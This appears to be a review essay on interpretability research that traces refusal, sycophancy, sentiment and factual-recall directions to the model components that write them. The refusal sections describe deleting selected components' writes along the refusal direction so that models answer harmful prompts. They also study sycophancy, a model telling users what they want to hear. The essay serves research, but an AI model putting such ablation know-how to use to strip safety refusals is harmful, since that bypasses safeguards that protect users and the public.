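Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in each of 13 open chat models that is necessary for refusing harmful requests. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Two studies from 2026 trace such directions to the model components that write them. Siu and colleagues analyze whole attention and MLP layers in four models. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu analyze connections between components in one model, and also study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

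### Each layer's share of the refusal direction

Siu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, Phi-4 Mini, Qwen3 4B and Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters. Their direction is the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts at the last token before the reply. Let $\delta$ be this difference, and let $\delta_c$ be the same difference calculated from the output of component $c$ alone. The component's share of the direction is

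$$\alpha_c = \frac{\delta_c \cdot \delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

Each component's share is $D_c$, the difference in its mean direct writes, divided by the gap in mean projection. The shares of all components add up to 1.

Attention layers had the largest single shares in all four models, while the MLP layers' shares were smaller and spread over more layers. This is partly because the MLP layers mostly wrote along the direction on both harmful and harmless prompts, so much of their contribution cancels in the difference between the two. Several attention layers wrote along it on harmful prompts, but wrote almost nothing or wrote against it on harmless ones.

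In Qwen and Mistral, one attention layer had a larger share than many later components, although it was seven to ten layers further from the target. Siu and colleagues suggest that the layers in between largely preserve what this layer wrote. The share can't test this because it includes a write even if a later layer cancels it, but the projection ratio could.

### Removing the writes of a selected set

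To find out which writes affect behaviour, Siu and colleagues deleted the part along $\delta$ from the outputs of a set of components. They measured how often the model then gave harmful replies to 512 held-out harmful prompts, and compared this with the rate after deleting the same part from the whole residual stream at the target layer. They began with every component before that layer and dropped components from the set one at a time, as long as the effect stayed nearly the same.

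| Model | Candidates | Selected attention layers | Selected MLP layers | Effect of selected set | Effect of all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 5 | 8 | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 29 | 2 | 9 | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39 | 4 | 7 | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The selected sets contain 28% to 48% of the candidates and reproduce 88% to 101% of the full effect. (Siu and colleagues don't make clear whether the last column gives shares of the full effect or plain success rates. The two would be similar, because the full intervention worked on more than 80% of prompts in every model.)

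Siu and colleagues call these sets sufficient because deleting their writes is enough to stop most refusals. In terms of $F$ and $N$, this is closer to a test of necessity, since it removes the selected writes and keeps the rest. The last column is closer to a test of sufficiency, since it shows the effect of deleting every other component's write along the direction. In Gemma and Phi, this deletion barely affected refusal, so the selected writes can maintain it almost alone. In Qwen and Mistral, the other components matter more, although they also outnumber the selected ones by more than two to one.

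The selected sets account for only 50% to 63% of the direction. The rest comes from components that contribute an average of 1% to 4% each. Removing the selected sets still has nearly the full effect, because a component's share of the direction doesn't measure how much its removal changes the projection. In the four-component example, MLP M contributes only 0.5 to the difference between the prompts, but deleting its write lowers the projection on the positive prompt by 4.0. The model may also stop refusing well before the projection reaches zero.

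The same distinction may explain a puzzling result in Qwen. MLP layers 12 and 14 had negative shares, which Siu and colleagues interpret as writing against refusal. Deleting a negative write should raise the projection and make refusal more likely. But leaving these layers' writes in place made the intervention about 10 percentage points less effective. One possible reason is that a layer with a negative share can still have a positive write. A layer that writes 2.0 on harmful prompts and 2.6 on harmless ones has a negative share, yet deleting its write lowers the projection on harmful prompts. Another possibility is that these layers normally oppose earlier writes along the direction, but begin to write along it once those writes are gone. Recording the layers' direct writes on harmful prompts, with and without the intervention, would show which explanation is right.

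The sets are not unique. When Siu and colleagues deleted the writes of all the initial candidates, leaving any one of them out of the deletion made almost no difference. Individual components mattered only after most of the others had been dropped from the set. At 55% to 73% of the removal steps, at least two components were practically tied. Breaking these ties at random changed some members of the set, but 8 to 12 components appeared every time, and the success rate varied by at most 2.8 points.

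The choice of thresholds matters more than Siu and colleagues suggest. They state that the success rate stayed within about five points of the main result for every threshold they tried. But in their own results, the loosest setting of the first selection stage lowered it from 92% to 74% in Phi, from 89% to 69% in Qwen and from 86% to 73% in Mistral. The claim is about right for the other settings.

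### A check on individual heads

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, applied a similar score to single attention heads. They wrote 213 groups of four matched prompts. Each group has one question that the model should refuse because it can't know the answer, one that it should refuse for safety reasons, and an acceptable version of each. These prompts give two refusal directions, one for each reason. At the layer where the directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models.

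Son and colleagues took the vector halfway between the two as a shared refusal direction and ranked heads by the difference in their direct writes along it. In all three models they tested, removing the top five heads lowered the projection more than removing random heads did. These top heads were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but were spread between 12% and 60% of the way through the model in Gemma.

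The shared direction doesn't cover either kind of refusal completely. If the two original directions have a cosine of $k$, the vector halfway between them has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + k}{2}}$$

with each. This comes to between 0.92 and 0.95 and leaves 10% to 15% of the squared length unexplained. The remainder concerns the reason for refusing. Late in the model, it separates words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what information is available. A direction computed only from harmful and harmless prompts, like the one Siu and colleagues used, contains both parts, so a component may get credit for representing the reason rather than for refusing.

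### Rebuilding the refusal projection

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that about 8% to 11% of the connections after a refusal direction carry its effect to the output, but this doesn't show which components wrote the direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu study the connections both before and after the direction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they used, has 260,956 possible connections between the input and the refusal projection at layer 15, summed over all prompt tokens. They projected the direction out at every layer in the corrupted run, then scored the connections with EAP-IG.

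A connected set of 699 connections, 0.27% of the total, reproduced almost the whole projection on 64 held-out prompts, with an $F$ of 98.8% and an $N$ of 93.9%. As with any result from this kind of corrupted run, these may not be the connections that first detect a harmful request.

For the behavioural test, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a separate set, the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, which they didn't require to form complete paths. They measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt:

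| Condition | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.94 |
| 3,000 selected connections removed | −9.73 |
| Same removal, projection restored at layer 15 | 4.10 |
| Same removal, whole state restored at layer 15 | 4.94 |
| Matched random connections removed (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 |

Restoring only the projection recovered 94.2% of the lost signal (95% confidence interval: 90.7% to 97.6%). When generating complete replies, the model refused 93.8% of the prompts normally, 95.3% when only the connections in the set kept their clean values, and 20.3% when those connections were removed.

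Knowing the direction also made it easier to find a circuit for the model's output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu joined the 699 connections to 10,000 later ones, passing on the whole state at layer 15 rather than only the projection. This combined circuit had an $F$ of 85.6%. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connections to reach a similar score with complete paths. The 10,699 highest-scoring connections from that search had an $F$ of only 71.1%. When only these connections kept their clean values, the model refused 51.6% of prompts, compared with 90.6% for the combined circuit.

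### Sycophancy needs many more connections

For sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu asked the same questions under two instructions, one encouraging sycophantic answers and one discouraging them. They computed two directions from the differences between these runs: a prompt direction at layer 15, taken from the last prompt token, and a response direction at layer 20, averaged over the reply. In the corrupted run, they changed only the projection, setting it to its value under the discouraging instruction instead of removing it.

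| Target | Connections | Complete paths? | $F$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt direction | 3,000 | No | 103.0% | 87.3% |
| Prompt direction | 3,403 | Yes | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Prompt direction | 16,451 | Yes | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Response direction | 3,000 | No | 97.9% | 89.5% |
| Response direction | 7,326 | Yes | 72.1% | 68.3% |
| Response direction | 14,656 | Yes | 77.1% | 69.7% |

The sets without complete paths score well because they include connections right next to the target. With complete paths, the prompt direction needed 16,451 connections to pass the 85% criterion for $F$, and the response direction never passed it. The 16,451 figure is rough, because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested only a few sizes and 3,403 connections already came close. Refusal needed far fewer connections, with 699 enough to reach almost 99%.

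So far, the corrupted runs had changed only the projection. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then repeated the search with the discouraging instruction itself as the corrupted run, which changes everything the instruction affects. This search found the 50 connections mentioned earlier. They rebuilt only 8.7% of the difference in the response projection, but removing them cut the sycophancy score from 80 to 46 on a scale from 0 to 100. That drop is about 60% of the way to the score of 22.8 under the discouraging instruction. Removing 50 random connections lowered the score only to 72.0.

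Complete paths were now far larger. A set of 200,000 connections from the input to the projection had an $F$ of 82.9%, still below the criterion. Paths to the model's output also had to be large. Removing 9,776 connections lowered the sycophancy score from 82 to 20, but keeping only these connections at their clean values gave a score of just 27. Keeping the score at 75 took about 100,000 connections. The smaller set is therefore necessary for sycophancy but not sufficient.

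Another experiment measured how much of the behaviour depends on the response direction at all. For each question, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu stored one sycophantic answer and one normal answer, and measured the model's preference as the difference between the average log-probabilities of their tokens. This preference was 0.25 under the encouraging instruction and −0.15 under the discouraging one. They then replaced parts of the layer-20 state in the encouraging run with values from the discouraging run, at every token of the reply:

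| Part replaced | Share of the preference shift removed |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the response direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except the projection | 48.5% |
| Whole state | 80.8% |

Most of the shift thus depends on content outside the direction. Replacing the whole state still left 19% of the shift, probably because later layers could still attend to the encouraging instruction in the prompt.

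### The refusal and sycophancy percentages are not comparable

The 94.2% for refusal and 29.7% for sycophancy come from very different comparisons, so they don't show that one direction explains nearly all of refusal but less than a third of sycophancy. In the refusal test, the corrupted run differed from the clean one only because the direction was missing. Removing connections could therefore eliminate only the direction and whatever later components compute from it, so restoring the projection was likely to repair most of the damage. In the sycophancy test, the two runs had different instructions, which changed much else in the residual stream.

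A comparable test for refusal would replace the layer-15 projection in a run on a harmful prompt with the projection from a matched harmless prompt, then compare the result with replacing the whole state. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu don't report one. They showed that deleting the projection at layer 15 makes the model favour compliance, so refusal depends on this direction. But a projection of zero may be far from its normal value on harmless prompts, and the result doesn't show how much of the natural difference between harmful and harmless prompts lies along the direction. They say that this result doesn't make natural refusal one-dimensional.

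The connection counts, 699 and 16,451, are somewhat easier to compare because both come from tests that changed only the projection. However, one test removed the projection at every layer, while the other set it to its value in a matched run.

When a direction captures only part of a trait, a correct attribution of its projection will miss components that affect the behaviour, such as those linked by the 50 sycophancy connections. If replacing the projection with its value from a natural comparison run removes only 30% of the behavioural difference, one can look for more directions or also attribute the behaviour itself.

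### Different kinds of sycophancy have different writers

Sycophancy may be hard to capture with one direction because it includes several behaviours. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used system prompts to give Gemma 2 three motives for agreeing with a user: warmth, a wish for approval, and fear of conflict. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the motive with 57.8% accuracy, but the activations separated the three motives perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The differences between the system prompts could produce this separation on their own, but accuracy was still 96.7% in a version without them, where only the situation suggested a motive.

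For each motive, Jain and colleagues then took the eight directions that best described the change in activations. Adding the corresponding change to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for approval, 86% for warmth and 40% for fear of conflict. Removing the directions had less than 7% of the maximum effect, which they interpret as evidence of redundancy. But the effect of removal was measured on a different scale. Its maximum is the disruption from setting the whole state at the last token to zero, which damages far more than sycophancy, so the removal percentages are bound to look small.

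The heads identified can also vary with the prompts used. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. They patched in each head's last-token output from a run without the opinion and measured how far the correct answer recovered. Important heads appeared in both early and later layers.

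Chen and colleagues tested which heads handle the user's opinion by using a control in which the correct answer moved from one letter to another and the user gave no opinion. The late heads mattered both with and without an opinion, and their effects in the two cases had a correlation of 0.85, so they probably retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. For the early heads, the correlation was only 0.26, and those with large effects mattered mainly when the user gave an opinion. Without this control, a researcher might mistake heads that retrieve answers for heads that respond to the user. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

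The ten most important early heads included eight of the original ten when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming its letter, when the question had no answer letters, or when the user objected only after the model had answered. When the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), the overlap fell to four, and the correlation across all early heads was 0.27. An overlap of four is still far more than the average of 0.2 expected from drawing ten of the 544 early heads at random. Several of the heads specific to doubt carry information about the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it.

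A direction computed from both prompts that state opinions and prompts that express doubt would mix these two groups of heads. It is safer to compute a separate direction for each kind of prompt and compare the component rankings before averaging anything.

These heads affect the model's answer, but that doesn't show that they write a particular sycophancy direction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks heads in three models with up to 8 billion parameters in two ways, by how much patching a head affects the answer and by how much the head's activation changes between the correct and wrong conditions. The two measures had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.61, so the size of the activation change explains at most 37% of the variance in the patching effects. Chen and colleagues suspect that the heads in that study track truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because the study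 found them by comparing correct and incorrect opinions. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing prompts with and without an opinion.

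## Sentiment and factual-attribute directions traced to their writers

A refusal direction responds to a whole request, but a single word such as "terrible" already expresses sentiment. The embedding can therefore write along a sentiment direction before any attention head or MLP layer runs. By contrast, factual attributes, such as the sport an athlete plays, usually don't appear in the prompt, so the model has to supply them from its weights.

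### Finding the sentiment direction

In 2023, Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. They wrote movie reviews from a template ("I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is") and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. They computed a direction in five ways: the difference of means, logistic regression weights, PCA (the direction along which the activations vary most), k-means (which splits the activations into two clusters without using the labels), and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction so that swapping the projection between a positive and a negative review changes the predicted word as much as possible.

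In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between these five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) concludes that all five are noisy estimates of the same direction. The methods agree less in other models. The cosine between the k-means and logistic regression directions is 0.46 in Gemma-2B, from Google's first Gemma generation, and the cosine between the k-means and DAS directions is 0.30 in StableLM-3B. In these models, a ranking of components could therefore depend heavily on the method used to find the direction.

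Even in Pythia, the directions had very different causal effects. The researchers replaced the projection in one layer with its value from a review of the opposite sentiment. They did this for the template reviews and for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real movie review phrases with human labels. The table shows how often the model's preference reversed in Pythia-1.4B, at the best layer for each method:

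| Direction | Template reviews | Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

DAS has an advantage on the template because it trains for exactly this effect. But it was not trained on the treebank, where it still did three times as well as the next best method. Training three dimensions instead of one lowered its success on the treebank to 39.4%, so the extra dimensions probably fitted the template rather than sentiment in general.

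Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If $x$ is that direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, then $x + y$ represents positive sentiment and $x - y$ represents negative sentiment. A component that adds positive sentiment writes $x + y$, and one that erases negative sentiment writes $-x + y$. Both have the same direct write along $y$, so one has to measure their writes along $x$ to tell them apart.

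### The heads that move sentiment to the last token

Tigges and colleagues traced the template task in GPT-2 small by path patching backwards from the output. No head or MLP output matters at the adjective and the verb themselves, so the embeddings seem to supply the sentiment there. Nine heads then move it to the last token, "is":

| Role | Heads |
|---|---|
| Read the adjective and verb, write at the second "movie" | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 |
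| Read "movie", write at "is" | 8.5, 9.10 |
| Read both "movie" and the adjective, write at "is" | 9.2 |
| Read the adjective and verb, write at "is" | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 |

Corrupting what heads 7.1 and 7.5 (layer 7, heads 1 and 5) send to heads 8.5 and 9.2 changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%. The route through "movie" therefore has an effect, but it seems to matter less than the direct route on such a short prompt.

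Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the projection onto the sentiment direction lowered it by 54.8%, so this direction accounts for about three quarters of the circuit's effect. These experiments all measure the model's answer, so attributing the sentiment projection itself would still require measuring what the heads write directly, first at "is" and then at "movie".

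The choice of layer also matters, because the projection at a word can change sign between layers. In GPT-2 small, the projection at "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" is negative in the first layers and positive later. With the k-means direction, the sign changed between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of 27 such examples. An attribution at layer 1 would explain the word's usual sentiment, while one at layer 10 would explain its sentiment in this sentence.

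Some MLP neurons whose output vectors have unusually high cosine similarity with the sentiment direction may contribute to this reversal. One neuron in layer 3 is active on "hesitate" after a negation. Tigges and colleagues split its input into direct contributions from earlier components and compared these for "I would not hesitate" and "I would always hesitate". The difference came mainly from MLP layer 2 and three attention heads. One of these heads, head 0 in layer 1, attends from "hesitate" to "not" in the first sentence but doesn't attend to "always" in the second. This trace covers only one pair of sentences and includes no interventions, and the researchers describe their neuron examples as anecdotal.

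### Sentiment gathered at commas

Models rely more on intermediate tokens when texts are longer. In one set of stories, Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The story ends "Jack feels very", and the model should give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous". In Pythia-2.8B, several heads attend from the last "Jack" and from "feels" mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties", rather than to "loves". Later heads read what these heads wrote at "Jack" and "feels", and write the answer. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation, because a token with no sentiment of its own stores the sentiment of a clause. They did not fully identify the heads that write the sentiment at the comma, so the chain of writers is incomplete there.

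They tested the commas by swapping the value vectors that heads read, with attention weights frozen. Swapping these vectors at the phrases before the commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, and swapping them at the punctuation alone lowered it by 37%. Punctuation became more important as filler text added distance after each character's preference. The ratio of the full stops' effect to that of the phrases before them rose from 0.29 with no filler to 1.15 with 22 tokens of filler.

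The study's best-known figures are that removing the sentiment direction destroys 76% of above-chance accuracy, and that removing it only at commas destroys 36%. They come from treebank reviews that contain at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and guessing would give 50%:

| DAS direction removed | Accuracy | Above-chance accuracy lost | Drop in logit difference |
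|---|---|---|---|
| At every token | 62% | 38 of 50 points = 76% | 71% |
| At commas only | 82% | 18 of 50 points = 36% | 18% |

Commas account for almost half of the loss in accuracy but only a quarter of the loss in logit difference. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer switches between positive and negative, so a modest drop in logit difference can change many borderline answers.

Two controls support the result. Removing random directions at every token changed both measures by less than 1%. Replacing the entire residual stream at each comma with its average over all commas lowered accuracy by 19 points, almost the same as removing only the sentiment direction there, so the other information at commas seems to matter little for this task.

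### What later work confirmed and changed

The 2024 version of the study extended the removal test to full-length reviews from the Internet Movie Database. Pythia-2.8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, so the direction isn't specific to single sentences. The researchers also repeated the value-swapping experiment in six more models. The table shows the drop in logit difference, where a drop of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed:

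| Model | Everything swapped | Phrases before commas | Commas and full stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 75% | 38% | 37% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 152% | 46% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 155% | 16% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | 152% | 68% | 42% |
| Gemma-7B | 120% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 181% | 71% | 72% |
| Qwen-7B | 145% | 32% | 36% |

Punctuation matters in every model, and in Mistral it matters far more than the phrases do. The two partial drops add up to the total in Pythia-2.8B (38% + 37% = 75%), but in Qwen-7B they add up to only 68%, less than half of the total. The rest of the drop may require both groups of tokens to change together, or it may come from words after the comma, such as "joins" in "and joins them".

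Researchers have recently questioned whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. Tigges and colleagues already suspected that their direction would split into more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event while varying what it calls usage factors. It first finds the direction that all the comparisons share, then tests whether the remaining differences are systematic or noise. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues study representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anger and sadness are both negative, so an attribution along a single sentiment direction can't explain why a model represents one and not the other.

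### Early studies of factual recall

The basic account of factual recall dates from 2023 and early 2024. In this account, when a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", early MLP layers add information about the Colosseum at the last token of its name. Attention then brings information about the relation, "in the country of", to the last token of the prompt. Finally, later heads read the information added at the name and write "Italy" at the last token of the prompt.

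In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) established the order of these steps by intervening on attention between tokens. The prediction depended first on information from the relation words and then, in later layers, on information from the subject. To locate where the attribute appears, they looked for attention layers whose output ranked the correct attribute first among all tokens in the vocabulary. In the subject's residual stream, the attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average.

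That rank may understate what the subject's token stores, because the information can lie along the pulled-back direction $u$ rather than the attribute's own output vector $v$. Geva and colleagues tested the enrichment step by putting early-layer states back at the subject's tokens. The rate at which attention layers extracted the attribute fell by up to 50%, and doing the same at other tokens had a weaker effect. Attribution therefore credits the early MLP layers only if the direction is pulled back to the subject's token.

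Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that recall is less of a single chain than this suggests. Several mechanisms write towards the answer separately. None is sufficient alone, but their sum favours the right attribute. Some heads read the subject and promote many facts about it, whatever the question is. Others read the relation and promote many plausible answers, whatever the subject is. Suppose their writes to three candidate answers are:

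| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither group alone can pick out Italy, because the subject heads write equally towards Italy and Rome, and the relation heads write equally towards Italy and France. Which group gets the credit therefore depends on the baseline. If the baseline is "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the relation heads write the same 2 towards Italy on both prompts, so the subject heads get all the credit. If it is "The Colosseum is in the city of", the relation heads get all the credit. Finding both groups requires both comparisons.

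Chughtai and colleagues also split each head's output by source token. They found that some heads add one contribution from the subject and another from the relation, so a single score for such a head would combine two mechanisms.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the enrichment step neuron by neuron, focusing on how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. In a pretrained model, they isolated five MLP layers that turn the tokens of an athlete's name into a linear representation of the sport, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. They ruled out some simple explanations of how these layers work, but considered the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure.

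One reason may be that looking up facts is largely memorisation. Knowing which sports a thousand athletes play gives no rule for predicting the next athlete's sport, so there may be no short algorithm to find. Attribution can still measure how much each layer or neuron writes along a "plays basketball" direction at the end of an athlete's name, but these measurements may not reduce to a simpler explanation.

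### Tracing relations to heads and tokens

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) study relations rather than attributes. They train a linear probe to identify which relation links two entities in a sentence, such as "child" or "crosses" (for a bridge and a river), and then trace the probe's prediction back to attention heads and tokens.

The prompt first shows a sentence with its two names blanked out and asks the model to complete it. The researchers then record the attention heads' outputs just before the second name. Showing the whole sentence first matters because the words that reveal the relation may come after that name.

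The probe doesn't read the residual stream. Its inputs are individual entries of individual heads' outputs, from every layer. For each relation, Popovič and Färber keep the 3,000 entries that best rank examples of that relation above the others, then train a linear classifier on the selected entries. Let $x_m$ be one entry and $W_{c,m}$ its weight for relation $c$. If the probe predicts relation $\hat c$, the score of head $h$ is

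$$\text{HeadScore}(h) = \sum_{m \in h} \Delta W_m\, x_m, \qquad \Delta W = W_{\hat c} - \sum_{c \neq \hat c} \pi_c W_c$$

The weights $\pi_c$ sum to 1 and are larger for relations to which the probe assigns higher probability. HeadScore therefore measures how much a head raises the predicted relation's score relative to its closest alternatives. Since $x_m$ is a sum over source tokens, applying the same formula to each token's part gives a TokenScore. Each set of scores sums exactly to the probe's margin, apart from a constant.

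The probe can weight the same coordinate differently for each head, whereas splitting the projection onto a concept direction uses one vector $v$ for all components. If head A writes 3 to a coordinate and head B writes −3, the two cancel in the residual stream, and no later component can use what A wrote. But the probe can give A's entry a weight of 1 and B's a weight of 0, so that A contributes 3 to the margin. A high HeadScore therefore doesn't show that the head's contribution survives in the residual stream.

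### How accurate the relation probes are

Popovič and Färber tested three Llama models and one Qwen model on FewRel, a dataset of sentences with labelled relations. In the main test, the probe had to choose between five relations after training on five examples of each:

| Probe input | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate head outputs | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
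| Total attention output | 83.7% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 75.1% |
| MLP activations | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 80.4% |
| Separate head outputs, first name's last token only | 65.0% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |

Keeping the heads' outputs separate helped in every model, which is consistent with adding them losing some information. Using only what heads read from the first name was much worse, so most of the evidence for the relation comes from other tokens. Part of this gap may come from the labels. In one sentence about a sea serpent from Norse mythology, the annotation marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but the TokenScores point to its other name, "Jörmungandr".

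The advantage of separate heads disappears when the probe has only one example of each relation. Their accuracy falls to 38–43%, compared with 59–66% for the total attention output, probably because the method selects irrelevant entries by chance. With one positive example and four negative ones, an irrelevant entry ranks the positive first a fifth of the time. Llama 3.1 8B has about 4.2 million head entries, so roughly 840,000 could look perfect by luck, and the method keeps only 3,000 per relation. With five positive examples and 20 negative ones, the expected number falls to about 80 if the entries are independent. HeadScores from a probe trained on very few examples are therefore likely to credit irrelevant heads.

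A harder test used all 16 relations, with sentences that mention the two names in either order. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 67% and 72%. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores ranged by relation from 99% for "constellation" to 40% for "part of". "Mother", "child" and "spouse" were also below 50%. The same sentence often expresses several of these family relations, as in one of the paper's examples, which describes a woman as the wife of one person and the mother of two others.

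Popovič and Färber found that precision was higher for relations with fewer possible answers and for pairs of entities with fewer other links between them. It was also higher when sentences about the relation resembled each other, and when fewer heads supplied 95% of the total absolute HeadScore. They suggest that this number of heads could indicate how good a probe is without labelled test data. But there are only 16 relations, and these properties overlap. For example, "constellation" has just 88 possible answers, and its pairs usually have no other link. We therefore can't tell from the correlations which property makes a relation easy to identify.

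The researchers also checked whether the probe was simply matching words. For each relation, they computed the words typical of its training examples and compared them with the TokenScores. The average rank correlation was only about 0.1, and strong agreement occurred in 5% to 8% of the probe's errors. They concluded that word matching is not the main explanation.

The evidence for this is mixed, because almost half of the positive TokenScore fell on words typical of the predicted relation. The check for strong agreement covered only errors, but a probe can also reach the right answer by matching words. Five examples are also too few to reveal all the typical words. A better test would be to replace "crosses" with a paraphrase and check whether the same heads still get high scores.

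### Direct writes and interventions in the two cases

The studies of sentiment and factual recall used different methods, and their claims don't all have the same support:

| Claim | Direct writes or probe scores | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine heads move sentiment in GPT-2 small (Tigges and colleagues) | | Path patching |
| Commas store sentiment (Tigges and colleagues) | | Value swaps, removal of the direction |
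| Neurons detect negated sentiment words (Tigges and colleagues) | Direct contributions | |
| The subject's token gathers facts before heads read it (Geva and colleagues) | Rank of the attribute | Early states put back |
| Several mechanisms add up to the answer (Chughtai and colleagues) | Direct writes by head and source token | |
| Some relations depend on fewer heads (Popovič and Färber) | HeadScores | |

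In the sentiment case, path patching showed that sentiment information passes through "movie" or a comma before reaching the last token. A ranking of direct writes at the last token would have missed this step. In the factual case, splitting each head's output by source token separated the subject's contribution from the relation's. Patching a whole head that reads both changes both contributions at once, so it would not have separated them.

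The writes also start in different components. For the template reviews, the embedding writes the sentiment and a few heads copy it from token to token. For facts, the early MLP layers write most of the content at the subject's token, and many later components each add part of the answer. Palit and colleagues likewise describe truthfulness as widely distributed. In Gemma 2 2B, their probe scores rise late for sentiment and near the middle for truthfulness.

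The relation study has the least causal support. Popovič and Färber state that their scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's own computation. A first causal test would be to take the heads with the highest HeadScores and replace their outputs with the ones they produce on a sentence about the same person but a different relation. If these heads carry the relation, the replacement should make the model name the wrong relative (for example, the person's mother instead of her child) more often than the same replacement in random heads from the same layers.
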